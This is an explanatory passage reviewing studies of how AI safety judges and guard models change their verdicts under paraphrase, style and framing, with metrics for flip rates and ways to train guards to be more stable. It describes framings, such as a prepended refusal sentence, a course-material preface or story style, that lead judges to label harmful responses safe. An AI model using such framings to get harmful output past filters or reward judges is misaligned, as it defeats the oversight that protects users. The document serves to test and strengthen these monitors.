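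Researchers then retrained an academic classifier for abusive text, adding 300 disguised examples that had fooled it to its training data. Its error-finding rates for the various changes fell from between 12 and 81.4 per cent to between 0 and 5.9 per cent. Accuracy on the original test set fell only slightly, from 91.5 to 91.2 per cent.

This shows that a few hundred examples can teach a classifier to recognize toxic text disguised in ways it has trained on. The retrained classifier was tested on the same types of change, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a new one. All the disguised test cases were also toxic, so a classifier that had learned to flag any strangely written text would have done equally well on them. The original test set might not have exposed that problem, but harmless messages with the same disguises would have.

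Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, applied the approach to sound, using 2,000 clips and 14 relations. Retraining again brought the error-finding rate close to zero. They warn that a heavily altered clip may stop being toxic, in which case the software is right to let it through. In the earlier text study, two annotators rated 1,100 altered sentences from 1 to 5, and the average scores were 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism. Even with averages this high, a minority of the sentences could have lost their toxic meaning.

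### Why many apparent flips are false alarms

Nobody can produce a paraphrase with the certainty of a programmer testing a squaring function, who can produce −*x* exactly and knows it must give the same result as *x*. To measure how much this matters, Cho and colleagues implemented 36 of their 191 relations and applied them to four language tasks, such as answering questions and judging sentiment. They ran about 561,000 test groups, each containing an original input and its altered versions, on three older models: GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2.

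The outputs violated the relation in 18 per cent of groups on average. The researchers examined 967 violations by hand and found that 62 per cent were real faults. The share of false alarms varied widely with the relation and the task, from 0 to 70 per cent according to *LLMORPH*, a description of the software (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026).

Faulty rewrites were the most common cause of false alarms. In one, a simulated spelling mistake turned "capital" into an unrecognisable string. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs, because the software sometimes treated "unknown" and a phrase with the same meaning as different answers. Comparison caused no trouble in a task with three fixed labels. Testers can therefore compare a guard model's "safe" and "unsafe" labels directly, but an assistant's free-text replies first have to go through a judge, which also makes mistakes.

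Cho and colleagues also had the correct answers to the original inputs. In about 27 per cent of groups, the model satisfied the relation but had answered the original wrongly, so a test of consistency alone would have passed these groups.

False alarms were much more common when the Oregon State researchers tested harm judgments in 2026. They made 1,836 altered requests using seven kinds of change, including word substitution, paraphrase and switching between first and third person. Automatic filters checked that each request was grammatical, fairly natural, close to the original in meaning and different enough in wording. Three guard models then classified the responses from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as refusing or complying, and a vote among the three gave 312 apparent flips from refusal to compliance.

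Three researchers reviewed all 312. They agreed that the altered request had kept its harmful intent in only 88 cases, or 28.2 per cent. The model had really complied in only 19 of those 88, or 6.1 per cent of all 312. But in a sample of 150 altered requests drawn from the whole set, they found that 89.3 per cent had kept their intent.

An invented example shows how the two figures are compatible. Suppose 900 of 1,000 rewrites keep the harmful meaning and 100 lose it. The model answers 3 per cent of the harmful rewrites (27) and 60 per cent of the harmless ones (60). Of these 87 apparent flips, 69 per cent are false alarms, even though 90 per cent of the rewrites keep the harmful meaning. A model that responds well to meaning will tend to flip where a rewrite has changed the meaning, so a tester has to check the rewrites that produced flips rather than a random sample of all rewrites.

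The 19 confirmed flips came from 11 of the 167 combinations of model and request that the researchers could test. They contradicted six of the nine published claims for which a refusal was the right test. The true number of flips may be higher, because nobody reviewed the responses that the guard models had labelled as refusals. The reviewers also found some cases hard to settle, and their agreement was 0.557 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

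### Checking that a rewrite keeps the meaning

Automatic similarity scores are a weak safeguard against rewrites that change a request's meaning. The Oregon State researchers converted each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept most kinds of rewrite only if their similarity to the original was at least 0.85 out of 1. But a rewrite can score highly even if it adds a word that matters. One of their examples adds "quietly" to a request about rejecting job applicants because of their gender. The word suggests concealment, which is arguably a new fact about the plan.

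A better check compares the facts one by one. Li and colleagues did this for their 285 prompts. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each prompt once, under instructions to keep the person or animal, the object, the setting, the numbers, the event and the two possible actions in their original order. It was not to add any hazard, moral rule or third option. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then compared each rewrite with its original without seeing each other's verdicts. Each judge returned four judgments:

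- whether the meaning was the same
- whether the rewrite kept the constraints of the task
- whether the English was natural
- whether the wording had changed substantially

The last check stops a near copy from counting as a successful paraphrase. The researchers dropped any rewrite that either judge rejected on any point, rather than repairing it, which left 262 matched prompts. They also read 50 paraphrases themselves and found no change of meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, a true error rate of up to about 6 per cent would still be compatible with that result.

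Strict filtering can make a model look more stable than it would be in use, because the 23 rejected rewrites may have included the boldest rewordings. Li and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the kinds of rewrite they tested.

Using one model as both paraphraser and judge would have been a much weaker check, because both jobs depend on the same interpretation of the request. A model that treats "never" as unimportant may drop the word when it rewrites the request and then approve the result. Suppose a model changes the meaning in 10 of every 100 rewrites. An independent judge that catches 80 per cent of these errors leaves 2 in the test, while a model that judges its own rewrites and catches only 20 per cent leaves 8. Each remaining error can produce a false flip or hide a real one.

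If the tested model writes the paraphrases, it may choose wording that it handles well. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 for their more complex rewrites while also testing it, and acknowledge that this may have biased the results. Their released software still uses the tested model for rewriting unless the user names another. Li and colleagues separated the roles more, but not completely. GLM 5.3 Flash was one of the four models they tested on the paraphrases, and GPT-5.6 Terra later labelled most of the answers.

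### Measuring stability and correctness

Suppose a test has *N* requests in *K* versions each, counting the plain prompt as one. Let *v*ᵢⱼ be the verdict on version *j* of request *i*, and *y*ᵢ the right verdict, which is the same for every version. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then

flip rate = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[*v*ᵢ₁, …, *v*ᵢ_K are not all equal]

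group accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[*v*ᵢⱼ = *y*ᵢ for every *j*].

An invented test with four requests shows how these differ from ordinary accuracy.

| Request | Right verdict | Verdicts on four versions | Flip? | All correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the fraudulent bank message | Refuse | Refuse, refuse, refuse, answer | Yes | No |
| Explain how to recognise such messages | Answer | Answer, answer, answer, answer | No | Yes |
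| Forge a letter from a bank | Refuse | Answer, answer, answer, answer | No | No |
| Explain how banks detect fraud | Answer | Answer, answer, refuse, answer | Yes | No |

The model gets 10 of 16 verdicts right, an accuracy of 62.5 per cent. Its flip rate is 50 per cent and its group accuracy is 25 per cent.

Group accuracy falls quickly as the number of versions grows. If a model is right 85 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it judges all ten versions of a request correctly about 20 per cent of the time (0.85¹⁰). Errors are rarely independent, though. Group accuracy would be 85 per cent if the errors all fell on the same requests, and 0 if every request had at least one. Ordinary accuracy therefore can't replace group accuracy, and group accuracies are comparable only when the tests use the same number of versions.

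For systems that give a score, such as a safety judge, the spread of the scores is also informative. With *s*ᵢⱼ as the score and *s̄*ᵢ as the average score for request *i*,

score variance = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*K*) Σⱼ (*s*ᵢⱼ − *s̄*ᵢ)².

Suppose scores above 0.5 count as harmful. Two versions that score 0.49 and 0.51 produce a flip with almost no variance, while scores of 0.05 and 0.45 produce no flip, although they are much further apart. The first case matters more in a deployed filter, but the second matters more when the scores serve as rewards in training, because the model learns from the size of the reward.

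None of these measures penalises a model for ignoring a fact that should change its verdict. For that, the tester needs *M* pairs in which an edit reverses the right verdict from *y*ₘ to *y*′ₘ. With *v*ₘ and *v*′ₘ as the verdicts before and after the edit,

rate of correct change = (1/*M*) Σₘ 1[*v*ₘ = *y*ₘ and *v*′ₘ = *y*′ₘ].

Both verdicts have to be right. Counting changed verdicts alone would reward a model that wrote the fraudulent message and then refused to write the warning. A model that refuses everything scores 0 on this measure, and so does one that answers everything.

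Published tests use several related measures whose numbers are not interchangeable. *MrGuard* (2025), which presents a multilingual guard model, reports the share of prompts that receive the same label in English and in one other language. If one of a request's ten versions gets a different label from the rest, 9 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 20 per cent, but the flip rate counts the whole request as a flip. The error-finding rate counts each altered text separately. If every text had eleven altered versions and exactly one of them caused an error, the error-finding rate would be 9 per cent and the flip rate 100 per cent.

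Entropy distinguishes a single odd verdict from an even split. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, uses four safety labels and averages

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*

over prompts, where *p* is the share of languages in which a prompt gets a given label. The result is 0 if all languages agree and 2 if they divide evenly among the four labels. One dissenting verdict out of eight gives 0.54, while a four-to-four split gives 1. The flip rate treats both as one flip.

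### Separating flips from chance

A model's verdict can vary even when the prompt doesn't. If it refuses a request 90 per cent of the time, two runs of the identical prompt disagree when the first refuses and the second answers, or the other way round. The probability is

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent.

Suppose a model gives one judgment of a request on 90 per cent of runs and the opposite judgment on the rest. If a tester runs the plain prompt once and a paraphrase once, the two judgments will disagree 18 per cent of the time even if the paraphrase has no effect. With ten runs, the chance of at least one disagreement rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 0.1¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A flip rate from ten versions therefore means little unless the tester has also run the same prompt ten times and counted the flips.

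This baseline varies widely among recent models. Li and colleagues ran each of their original prompts four times. At its lowest reasoning setting, MiniMax M3 made both choices at least once on 75 per cent of the prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 8 per cent. When MiniMax M3 could decide how long to reason, its figure fell to 16 per cent. A baseline measured on one model or setting therefore can't be used for another. Choosing the most deterministic settings helps, but as Zheng and colleagues note, differences in software and hardware can still change the output.

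The baseline should include repeated runs of the reworded prompt as well. Suppose a model refuses the plain prompt with probability *p* and the reworded one with probability *q*. The probability that one run of each disagrees, minus the average disagreement between two runs of the same prompt, is

[*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)².

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.6, the two versions disagree 42 per cent of the time. Repeated runs of the same prompt disagree 18 per cent of the time for the plain version and 48 per cent for the reworded one, an average of 33 per cent. The remaining 9 points are due to the rewording and equal (0.9 − 0.6)². Subtracting only the plain prompt's 18 per cent would leave 24 points and overstate the effect.

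Squaring also makes small effects hard to see. If the refusal rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent, disagreement rises by only one percentage point, though the number of harmful answers doubles. With enough runs, it is better to estimate *p* and *q* separately and report the difference.

Tests that look for at least one failure need particular care because a failure can happen by chance. The Oregon State set contains about 21 altered versions of each request that was altered. A model that refused 99 per cent of the time regardless of wording would still have a 19 per cent chance of answering at least one of 21 versions. To check whether their apparent flips were due to chance, the researchers ran the altered prompts four more times. About 80 per cent of the new responses again counted as compliance, so chance explains only a small part of the 312.

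Rerunning the tests doesn't reveal faulty rewrites, however. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 of their violations nine more times, and 28 per cent recurred in every run. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21 per cent of the real faults recurred every time, compared with 46 per cent of the false alarms caused by bad rewrites. A model will keep answering a request that has lost its harmful meaning. Keeping only the most repeatable flips could therefore raise the share of false alarms, unless someone first checks that the rewrites kept the original meaning.

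### How much a result can show

A test can find no flips even when the true flip rate is above zero. If the true rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no flips in 100 independent requests is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when *r* is about 3 per cent. When a test finds no flips, dividing 3 by the number of requests gives roughly the highest flip rate consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent at the same confidence level, a tester would need about 3,000 requests without a flip.

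That rule assumes the requests are independent, and often they aren't. Li and colleagues made their 285 prompts from 34 basic scenes, partly by swapping one breed of dog for another. With 285 independent prompts and no flips, the upper limit would be about 1 per cent. If prompts from the same scene always behaved alike, the test would contain only 34 independent cases, and the limit would be about 8 per cent. Paraphrasing the same requests doesn't solve this, because it tests each request more thoroughly without adding new ones.

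The researchers allowed for the problem by resampling whole scenes. A program draws 34 scenes at random from the original 34, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result using all the prompts and responses from the chosen scenes. The program repeats this many times, and the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results is the uncertainty interval.

On the 262 matched prompts, paraphrasing changed the four models' rates of choosing the low-risk person or animal by between −5.6 and +2.1 percentage points. All the intervals included zero, so the researchers detected no reliable shift. For one model, Jev 1.13, the interval ran from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10, so a large effect in either direction is still possible.

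The average can also stay the same when individual verdicts flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. GLM 5.3 Flash chose the person or animal at least once in four runs on 105 of the original prompts and 105 of the paraphrases (40.08 per cent of each), but these may not be the same 105 prompts. To count the flips caused by paraphrasing, a tester has to compare the verdicts prompt by prompt and subtract the flips that repeated runs produce by chance.

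## Testing and training the models that label text as harmful

Anyone who wants to know whether framing changes an assistant's behaviour should first check the model that scores its answers. Suppose an assistant answers a share *h* of requests harmfully. If the judge misses a share *m* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *a* of the harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful answers is

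*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*a*.

When *m* and *a* vary with style, this figure changes whenever the assistant changes style, even if *h* stays the same. If the judge's verdicts also serve as a training reward, training favours harmful content in the style where the judge misses it most often.

### How style affects a judge's verdict

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four openly available judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful. Another model, Mistral Nemo, rewrote each response as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story, under instructions to keep the meaning and the information. New human labels for the rewritten responses agreed almost perfectly with the original ones, so a reliable judge should have had the same error rates in every style. The story versions gave these results:

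| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original → story | Harmless responses flagged, original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

The first three judges missed more harm in stories but also raised fewer false alarms, so the story style moved their verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the content was harmful. Llama Guard's verdicts moved slightly the other way. Lists made little difference to any of the judges, while the news style doubled the HarmBench judge's miss rate to 24 per cent.

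With only 50 harmful responses, each one counts for 2 percentage points, so WildGuard's rise is a net change of five responses. Even if no verdict moved in the other direction, five changes would all go the same way by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The HarmBench judge's rise of 24 points is much harder to explain by chance.

An error of that size could lead a tester to the wrong conclusion. Suppose an assistant answers 30 per cent of requests harmfully in both styles, and the HarmBench judge makes mistakes at the rates in the table. The tester would measure a harmful rate of 42 per cent for ordinary answers and 29 per cent for stories, and might conclude that the assistant is safer when it writes fiction. If the judge's label were also the reward, with 1 for "safe" and 0 for "harmful", a harmful answer would receive an average reward of 0.12 in the original style and 0.36 as a story.

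Some judge models compare two responses and choose the safer one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, studied 11 such judges using 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. In their first test, they paired each response with a copy of itself that opened with an apology. The two were equally safe, so the right answer was a tie. A judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose the apologetic copy minus the share in which it chose the original. A judge would score 0 if it always declared a tie or if it chose each version equally often.

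Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apology by 39 to 97 points, with GPT-4 Turbo the highest. Command R scored 49 points against it, and Command R Plus was close to 0. Lengthening a response without changing its meaning had less effect, and most judges that reacted to length favoured the shorter version.

The second test resembled a real evaluation. The judges compared answers from two different models, and the researchers then added the apology to every answer from one model. This changed that model's share of wins by up to 15 percentage points. The effect was smaller than in the first test, probably because the answers also differed in other ways that could decide the comparison. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the share by up to 29 points, while extra length changed it by 2 points at most.

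A judge's agreement with human labels did not reliably predict its resistance to these effects. If most of the safe responses in a labelled collection contain an apology, a judge can agree with people by detecting apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also took a majority vote among three judges, chosen partly because their biases might cancel out. This jury was more robust than most single judges but remained sensitive to apologies and order. Voting removes errors that judges make independently but not a bias that most of them share, and two of the three had favoured the apologetic copy by 46 and 66 points in the first test.

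These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Changes in style hardly affected most of the judges in a September 2026 study.

### What one added sentence can do

Rewriting a whole response leaves some doubt about whether the harm stayed the same. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoided this by leaving each response unchanged and adding fixed text before or after it. They tested eight judges, one of them a simple keyword filter, on 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals, using nine different additions. They also ran most of the judges three times on the unaltered responses to see how often the verdict changed by chance.

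The keyword filter correctly passed 287 refusals, but labelled all of them unsafe when they began with an added sentence announcing the requested information. Among the other seven judges, the two largest effects came from sentences added before harmful text. One addition declined the request and then introduced the text as hypothetical, and the other presented it as material for a university course. The table gives the share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that became "safe", and the share of unaltered responses on which three runs did not all agree.

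| Judge | Refusal added | Course added | Disagreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% (altered responses only) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

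Judges differ in which additions affect them. The course sentence had the largest effect on Llama Guard 4 but barely affected GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed no more under any of the nine additions than it did between identical runs. DeepSeek-Chat varied so much between identical runs that the study can't show whether the additions affected it.

Adding either of these sentences leaves the harmful instructions just as usable, so the right verdict stays the same, although someone could object that both change the content by adding a claim as well as a tone. Additions that changed only the tone, such as a disclaimer or a passage of ethical reflection, had a much smaller effect. Together they reversed 2.1 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7 per cent of Llama Guard 4's. The evidence that tone alone has an effect is only suggestive, because no single tone-only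 addition produced a reliable shift towards wrong verdicts after Zhou and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

Running the judge three times and taking the majority verdict reduced GPT-4o-mini's figure only from 19.9 to 18.2 per cent. The errors were concentrated in certain subjects. The added refusal reversed 46 per cent of the verdicts GPT-4o-mini had got right on disinformation, but none of its 17 correct verdicts on malware and hacking. An average over all subjects would therefore understate the problem for a tester who studies disinformation.

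Some additions improved the verdicts. When the researchers added a moralising passage to the end of harmful responses, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 that it had previously missed and still flagged all those it had caught before. The new verdicts are correct, but the responses were just as harmful without the passage.

Two people labelled a sample that included 100 of the flips to check whether they were errors. One of the two people was an author and labelled most of the sample alone. They found that the judge was wrong in 90 of the flips. In the other ten, the original label was wrong because a supposed refusal contained usable harmful content. The study did not test the strongest models as judges, and the responses came from models two generations old.

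Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting "style sensitivity" next to any safety score. A tester would apply the same additions to the responses being scored, run the judge again and publish the share of verdicts that change. Suppose two assistants each answer 30 per cent of requests harmfully, but one opens those answers with the refusal sentence. A judge with GPT-4o-mini's weakness, but otherwise accurate, would measure 24 per cent for that assistant and 30 per cent for the other. Readers who knew the judge's style sensitivity would have reason to doubt the six-point difference.

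### How training data and instructions affect a judge

Refusal phrases have this effect partly because of how developers build training data. Feng and colleagues found that every refusal in WildGuardMix was labeled "unharmful". They then tested nine guards by trying three refusal sentences at the start of each harmful response, and counted a failure if any of them changed a correct verdict to "unharmful". For comparison, they did the same with three sentences that weren't refusals, one of which named the capital of France.

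WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, stopped detecting 37.7 per cent of the harmful responses when they contained the refusal sentences, compared with 0.7 per cent when they contained the others. It had originally detected only 67 per cent of the harmful responses, so the refusal sentences made it miss more than half of those it had caught. More complete refusals also had a larger effect. "I cannot" changed 4.6 per cent of verdicts, while "I cannot fulfill your request" changed 21.4 per cent.

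Two other guards were trained on Aegis2, a data set that includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses. Some of these refuse outright, while others offer different help, explain the danger or move the conversation to a safer subject. The two guards failed on 5.6 and 4.9 per cent of the harmful responses, close to their failure rates with the unrelated sentences. These results fit the idea that a guard relies less on refusal phrases when some of its safe training examples don't contain one. But the guards also have different underlying models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

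Guards can use keywords as a shortcut, as well as refusals. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues found in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that guards often rely on keywords that happened to accompany certain labels in training, and perform much worse when the keywords in the test data follow a different pattern.

A developer can reduce the effect of refusal phrases without retraining the whole guard. Feng and colleagues searched for the small set of internal components that caused the effect and suppressed them. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent, while the guards recognised real refusals about as well as before. The search used only refusals at the start of responses, but the change also helped when the refusal came in the middle or at the end, which suggests that it removed more than a reaction to one position.

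Better instructions can help a general-purpose model used as a judge. In the September 2026 study, GPT-4o-mini's failure rate was 19.9 per cent with one set of instructions and 1.7 per cent with another. The better set was short, with instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content. The other set also included an instruction to judge content instead of tone, and a warning that a response may refuse first and then supply the harmful details. A developer can't tell whether instructions will work by reading them, and so has to test them.

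Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much the wording of a judge model's instructions affects its harm judgments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses of six models to 400 requests under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent. Some sets had the judge examine each claim separately or take the role of an expert, but most of the variation came from wording alone. Even between sets with the same structure and role, the rate differed by up to 20.1 percentage points.

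Most of this variation came from requests involving copyright, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between sets, compared with at most 5.4 points on any other subject. People can disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful, and the answer may change with the wording. The highest and lowest of the six models kept their places in the ranking, but models with similar rates often swapped. Zhang had no human labels to show which instructions gave the most accurate results, so the study measures disagreement rather than error.

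Harm labels also depend on the choice of judge. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges disagreed strongly about the same English responses even when they used the same six criteria. A Claude Haiku model labelled most responses in one category unsafe because it treated advice in regulated fields as something a language model should not give. A tester who changes the judge between two evaluations may therefore be measuring a difference between the judges' policies.

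### When a judge should change its verdict

A judge whose labels don't change with style can still apply the wrong rule. Under OpenAI's protections for teenagers, for example, an answer that is acceptable for an adult may be unacceptable for a 14-year-old. A judge that gave the answer the same label in both cases would appear stable, but if its labels were used as a reward in training, the assistant would learn to ignore the user's age.

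Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether judges follow changes in policy. They gave 13 judges the same prompts under different definitions of what was unsafe. A new definition might permit sexual content, for instance, or prohibit even neutral information about a sensitive subject. The researchers measured

(1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[verdict on prompt *i* under the new policy ≠ verdict under the old policy],

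and also checked the verdicts against labels for the new policy, since a judge can change the wrong verdicts. Here, unlike with paraphrases, a judge that never changes its verdict is failing. The judges mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training, even when the instructions said otherwise.

The judges made better use of information about what a prompt meant than of new policies in their instructions. In a second experiment, the researchers tested them on 194 prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, close to when the judges' training data ended. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, by 0.06 on average. An unrelated explanation had no notable effect. A tester can therefore expect an explanation to help a judge understand an unfamiliar prompt, but a new policy in the instructions may not change its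 verdicts.

### Training a guard on sets of paraphrases

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tried to make guards more stable without collecting new labels. Their guards score a response from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning safe, and label it unsafe if the score is below 0.5. Developers instruct such guards to judge the response alone, although the guards also see the user's prompt.

Small changes in wording could have large effects. One guard gave a score of 0.98 to a brief apology for not answering, but 0.41 to a sentence declining unsafe conversation. Average scores conceal such cases. Llama Guard 3 8B gave an average score of 0.976 across prompts to one chatty suggestion to change the subject, but on at least one prompt it scored that sentence 0.99 lower than a standard refusal.

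The training has four steps:

1. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, writes responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a data set about hate speech, and paraphrases each response several times.
2. The same model checks whether each paraphrase keeps the meaning, and the researchers discard those it rejects.
3. The guard scores every version in a set, and a program turns the scores *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ into one shared target, *p̂*.
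4. Training adjusts the guard to reduce the average distance between the scores and the target, known as the L1 loss:

(1/*n*) Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*|.

The researchers trained a small set of added weights and left the rest of the guard unchanged. At each training step, the program recalculated the target from the guard's current scores. The training used no labels for whether a response was harmful, so the result depends heavily on how the program chooses the target.

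Suppose a guard gives five versions of a response the scores 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90, and labels three unsafe and two safe. The simplest target is the mean, 0.47. The median, 0.30, is less sensitive to extreme scores.

Pinneri and Louizos propose a third target that takes account of the shape of the distribution. The program first converts each score into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which gives −1.39, −1.10, −0.85, 0.85 and 2.20. It then calculates Bowley skewness from the quartiles, the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the ordered list:

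(*Q*₁ + *Q*₃ − 2*Q*₂) / (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁) = (−1.10 + 0.85 + 1.69) / (0.85 + 1.10) ≈ 0.74.

A clearly positive result means that a few versions scored much higher than the rest. The program then uses the score a quarter of the way up the list, 0.25, as the target. The loss is (0.05 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.65)/5 = 0.24, and most of it comes from the two versions that the guard labelled safe. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, the program instead uses the 40th percentile, slightly below the middle.

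The mean is riskier because a few high scores can pull it above 0.5. If the two highest scores were 0.90 and 0.95, the mean would be 0.52, while the skew-aware target would still be 0.25. Training towards the mean would make the guard label all five versions safe, including the three it had labelled unsafe. The flip rate for that response would fall to zero, but if the response is harmful, the guard would miss it in every wording.

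This happened to some extent in the experiments. Training towards the mean often gave the lowest flip rates, but it raised scores in general and reduced accuracy. Some guards no longer gave any response a score in the lowest quarter of the scale. Skew-aware training allowed more flips but improved accuracy for five of the six guards.

The skew-aware target isn't always cautious. Suppose the scores are 0.10, 0.30, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. Their skewness is −0.74, so the program uses the 75th percentile, 0.75. If the response is harmful and the guard detected the harm in only two wordings, training will make it miss the harm in those two as well. No rule based only on the guard's own scores can prevent this, because the same five scores could come from a harmful or a harmless response. A guard that gave every text 0.99 would have a loss of zero under all three targets.

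### Results for six guards

Pinneri and Louizos trained a larger and a smaller guard from each of three families and measured their flip rates on paraphrased responses. They measured accuracy separately on BeaverTails, a collection of responses with human safety labels. The last two columns of the table group the responses by how the guard labeled the original wording.

| Guard | Average flip rate | Accuracy | Flips, original labelled unsafe | Flips, original labelled safe |
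|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% |
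| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% |

The average flip rate fell by 45 to 81 per cent, and accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points. This gain in accuracy is evidence that the training did more than make the guards' errors consistent. But both ShieldGemma models still labelled fewer than half of the BeaverTails responses correctly, so they remained unreliable despite being much more stable.

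The average flip rate is misleading here because it gives equal weight to three bands of responses, however many responses each contains. The researchers divided the original responses by score into confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more), then calculated a flip rate for each band. For Llama Guard 3 8B before training, the rates were 50.00, 83.33 and 0.25 per cent, which average 44.5 per cent. If most responses were in the confidently safe band, the overall share with a flip could have been far lower.

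The bands probably contained very different numbers of responses. The study gives no counts, but the percentages provide some clues. One guard had a flip rate of 0.06 per cent among confidently safe responses, which requires at least about 1,500 responses in that band. By contrast, the 59.09 per cent rate for originals that Llama Guard 3 8B labelled unsafe could be 13 out of 22. If so, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 39 to 77 per cent, and the fall to 50 per cent after training could be chance.

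The last two columns of the table do not use the three bands. They show that flips became rarer among originals labelled unsafe for all six guards, but more common among originals labelled safe for five of them. Whether training reduces the total number of originals with a flip depends on how many are in each group. Suppose ShieldGemma 2B labels 40 of 1,000 originals unsafe, both before and after training. At the rates in the table, the number with a flip would rise from about 34 to about 48, even though the average flip rate falls by 81 per cent. The total would fall only if the guard labelled more than about 8 per cent of the originals unsafe.

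### Unfamiliar styles and confidence scores

To see whether the training worked beyond ordinary paraphrases, the researchers rewrote responses in four styles that the guards had not trained on: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. Before training, these styles flipped the guards' labels on 6 to 49 per cent of confidently safe responses, compared with less than 1 per cent for ordinary paraphrases. Testing only ordinary paraphrases would therefore have made the guards look much more stable than they were.

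The training carried over to new styles. Afterwards, flips became rarer for all six guards among responses confidently judged unsafe, but among those confidently judged safe, the flip rate rose for three guards and fell for three. It rose from 6.5 to 10.0 per cent for Llama Guard 3 8B, from 13.3 to 17.0 per cent for the 1B version, and from 18.9 to 26.9 per cent for Granite Guardian 8B. It fell from 49.4 to 30.3 per cent for Granite Guardian 2B, from 9.7 to 4.0 per cent for ShieldGemma 9B, and slightly for ShieldGemma 2B.

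Pinneri and Louizos also report that the training improved calibration, the match between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. If a guard is 90 per cent confident in each of 100 verdicts and 70 are right, the gap is 0.20. Expected calibration error groups verdicts by confidence and averages these gaps, weighting each group by its size. This error fell from 0.283 to 0.185 for the smaller Llama Guard and from 0.256 to 0.183 for the larger one. ShieldGemma improved less. Both Granite models, which had been the best calibrated, got worse. The error rose from 0.047 to 0.089 for the smaller and from 0.087 to 0.127 for the larger.

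The researchers see this as a sign of a deeper connection between consistency and calibration. A simpler explanation that fits all six guards is that the training made their scores less extreme, which helps a guard that is too confident but harms one whose confidence was already about right. The corrections the guards needed afterwards also support this explanation. The researchers corrected the scores with temperature scaling, which divides a score's log-odds by a number *T* chosen to fit labelled examples. Values above 1 reduce confidence and values below 1 increase it. Before training, the best *T* for the two Granite models was close to 1, but afterwards it was 0.75 and 0.57, which means they had become underconfident.

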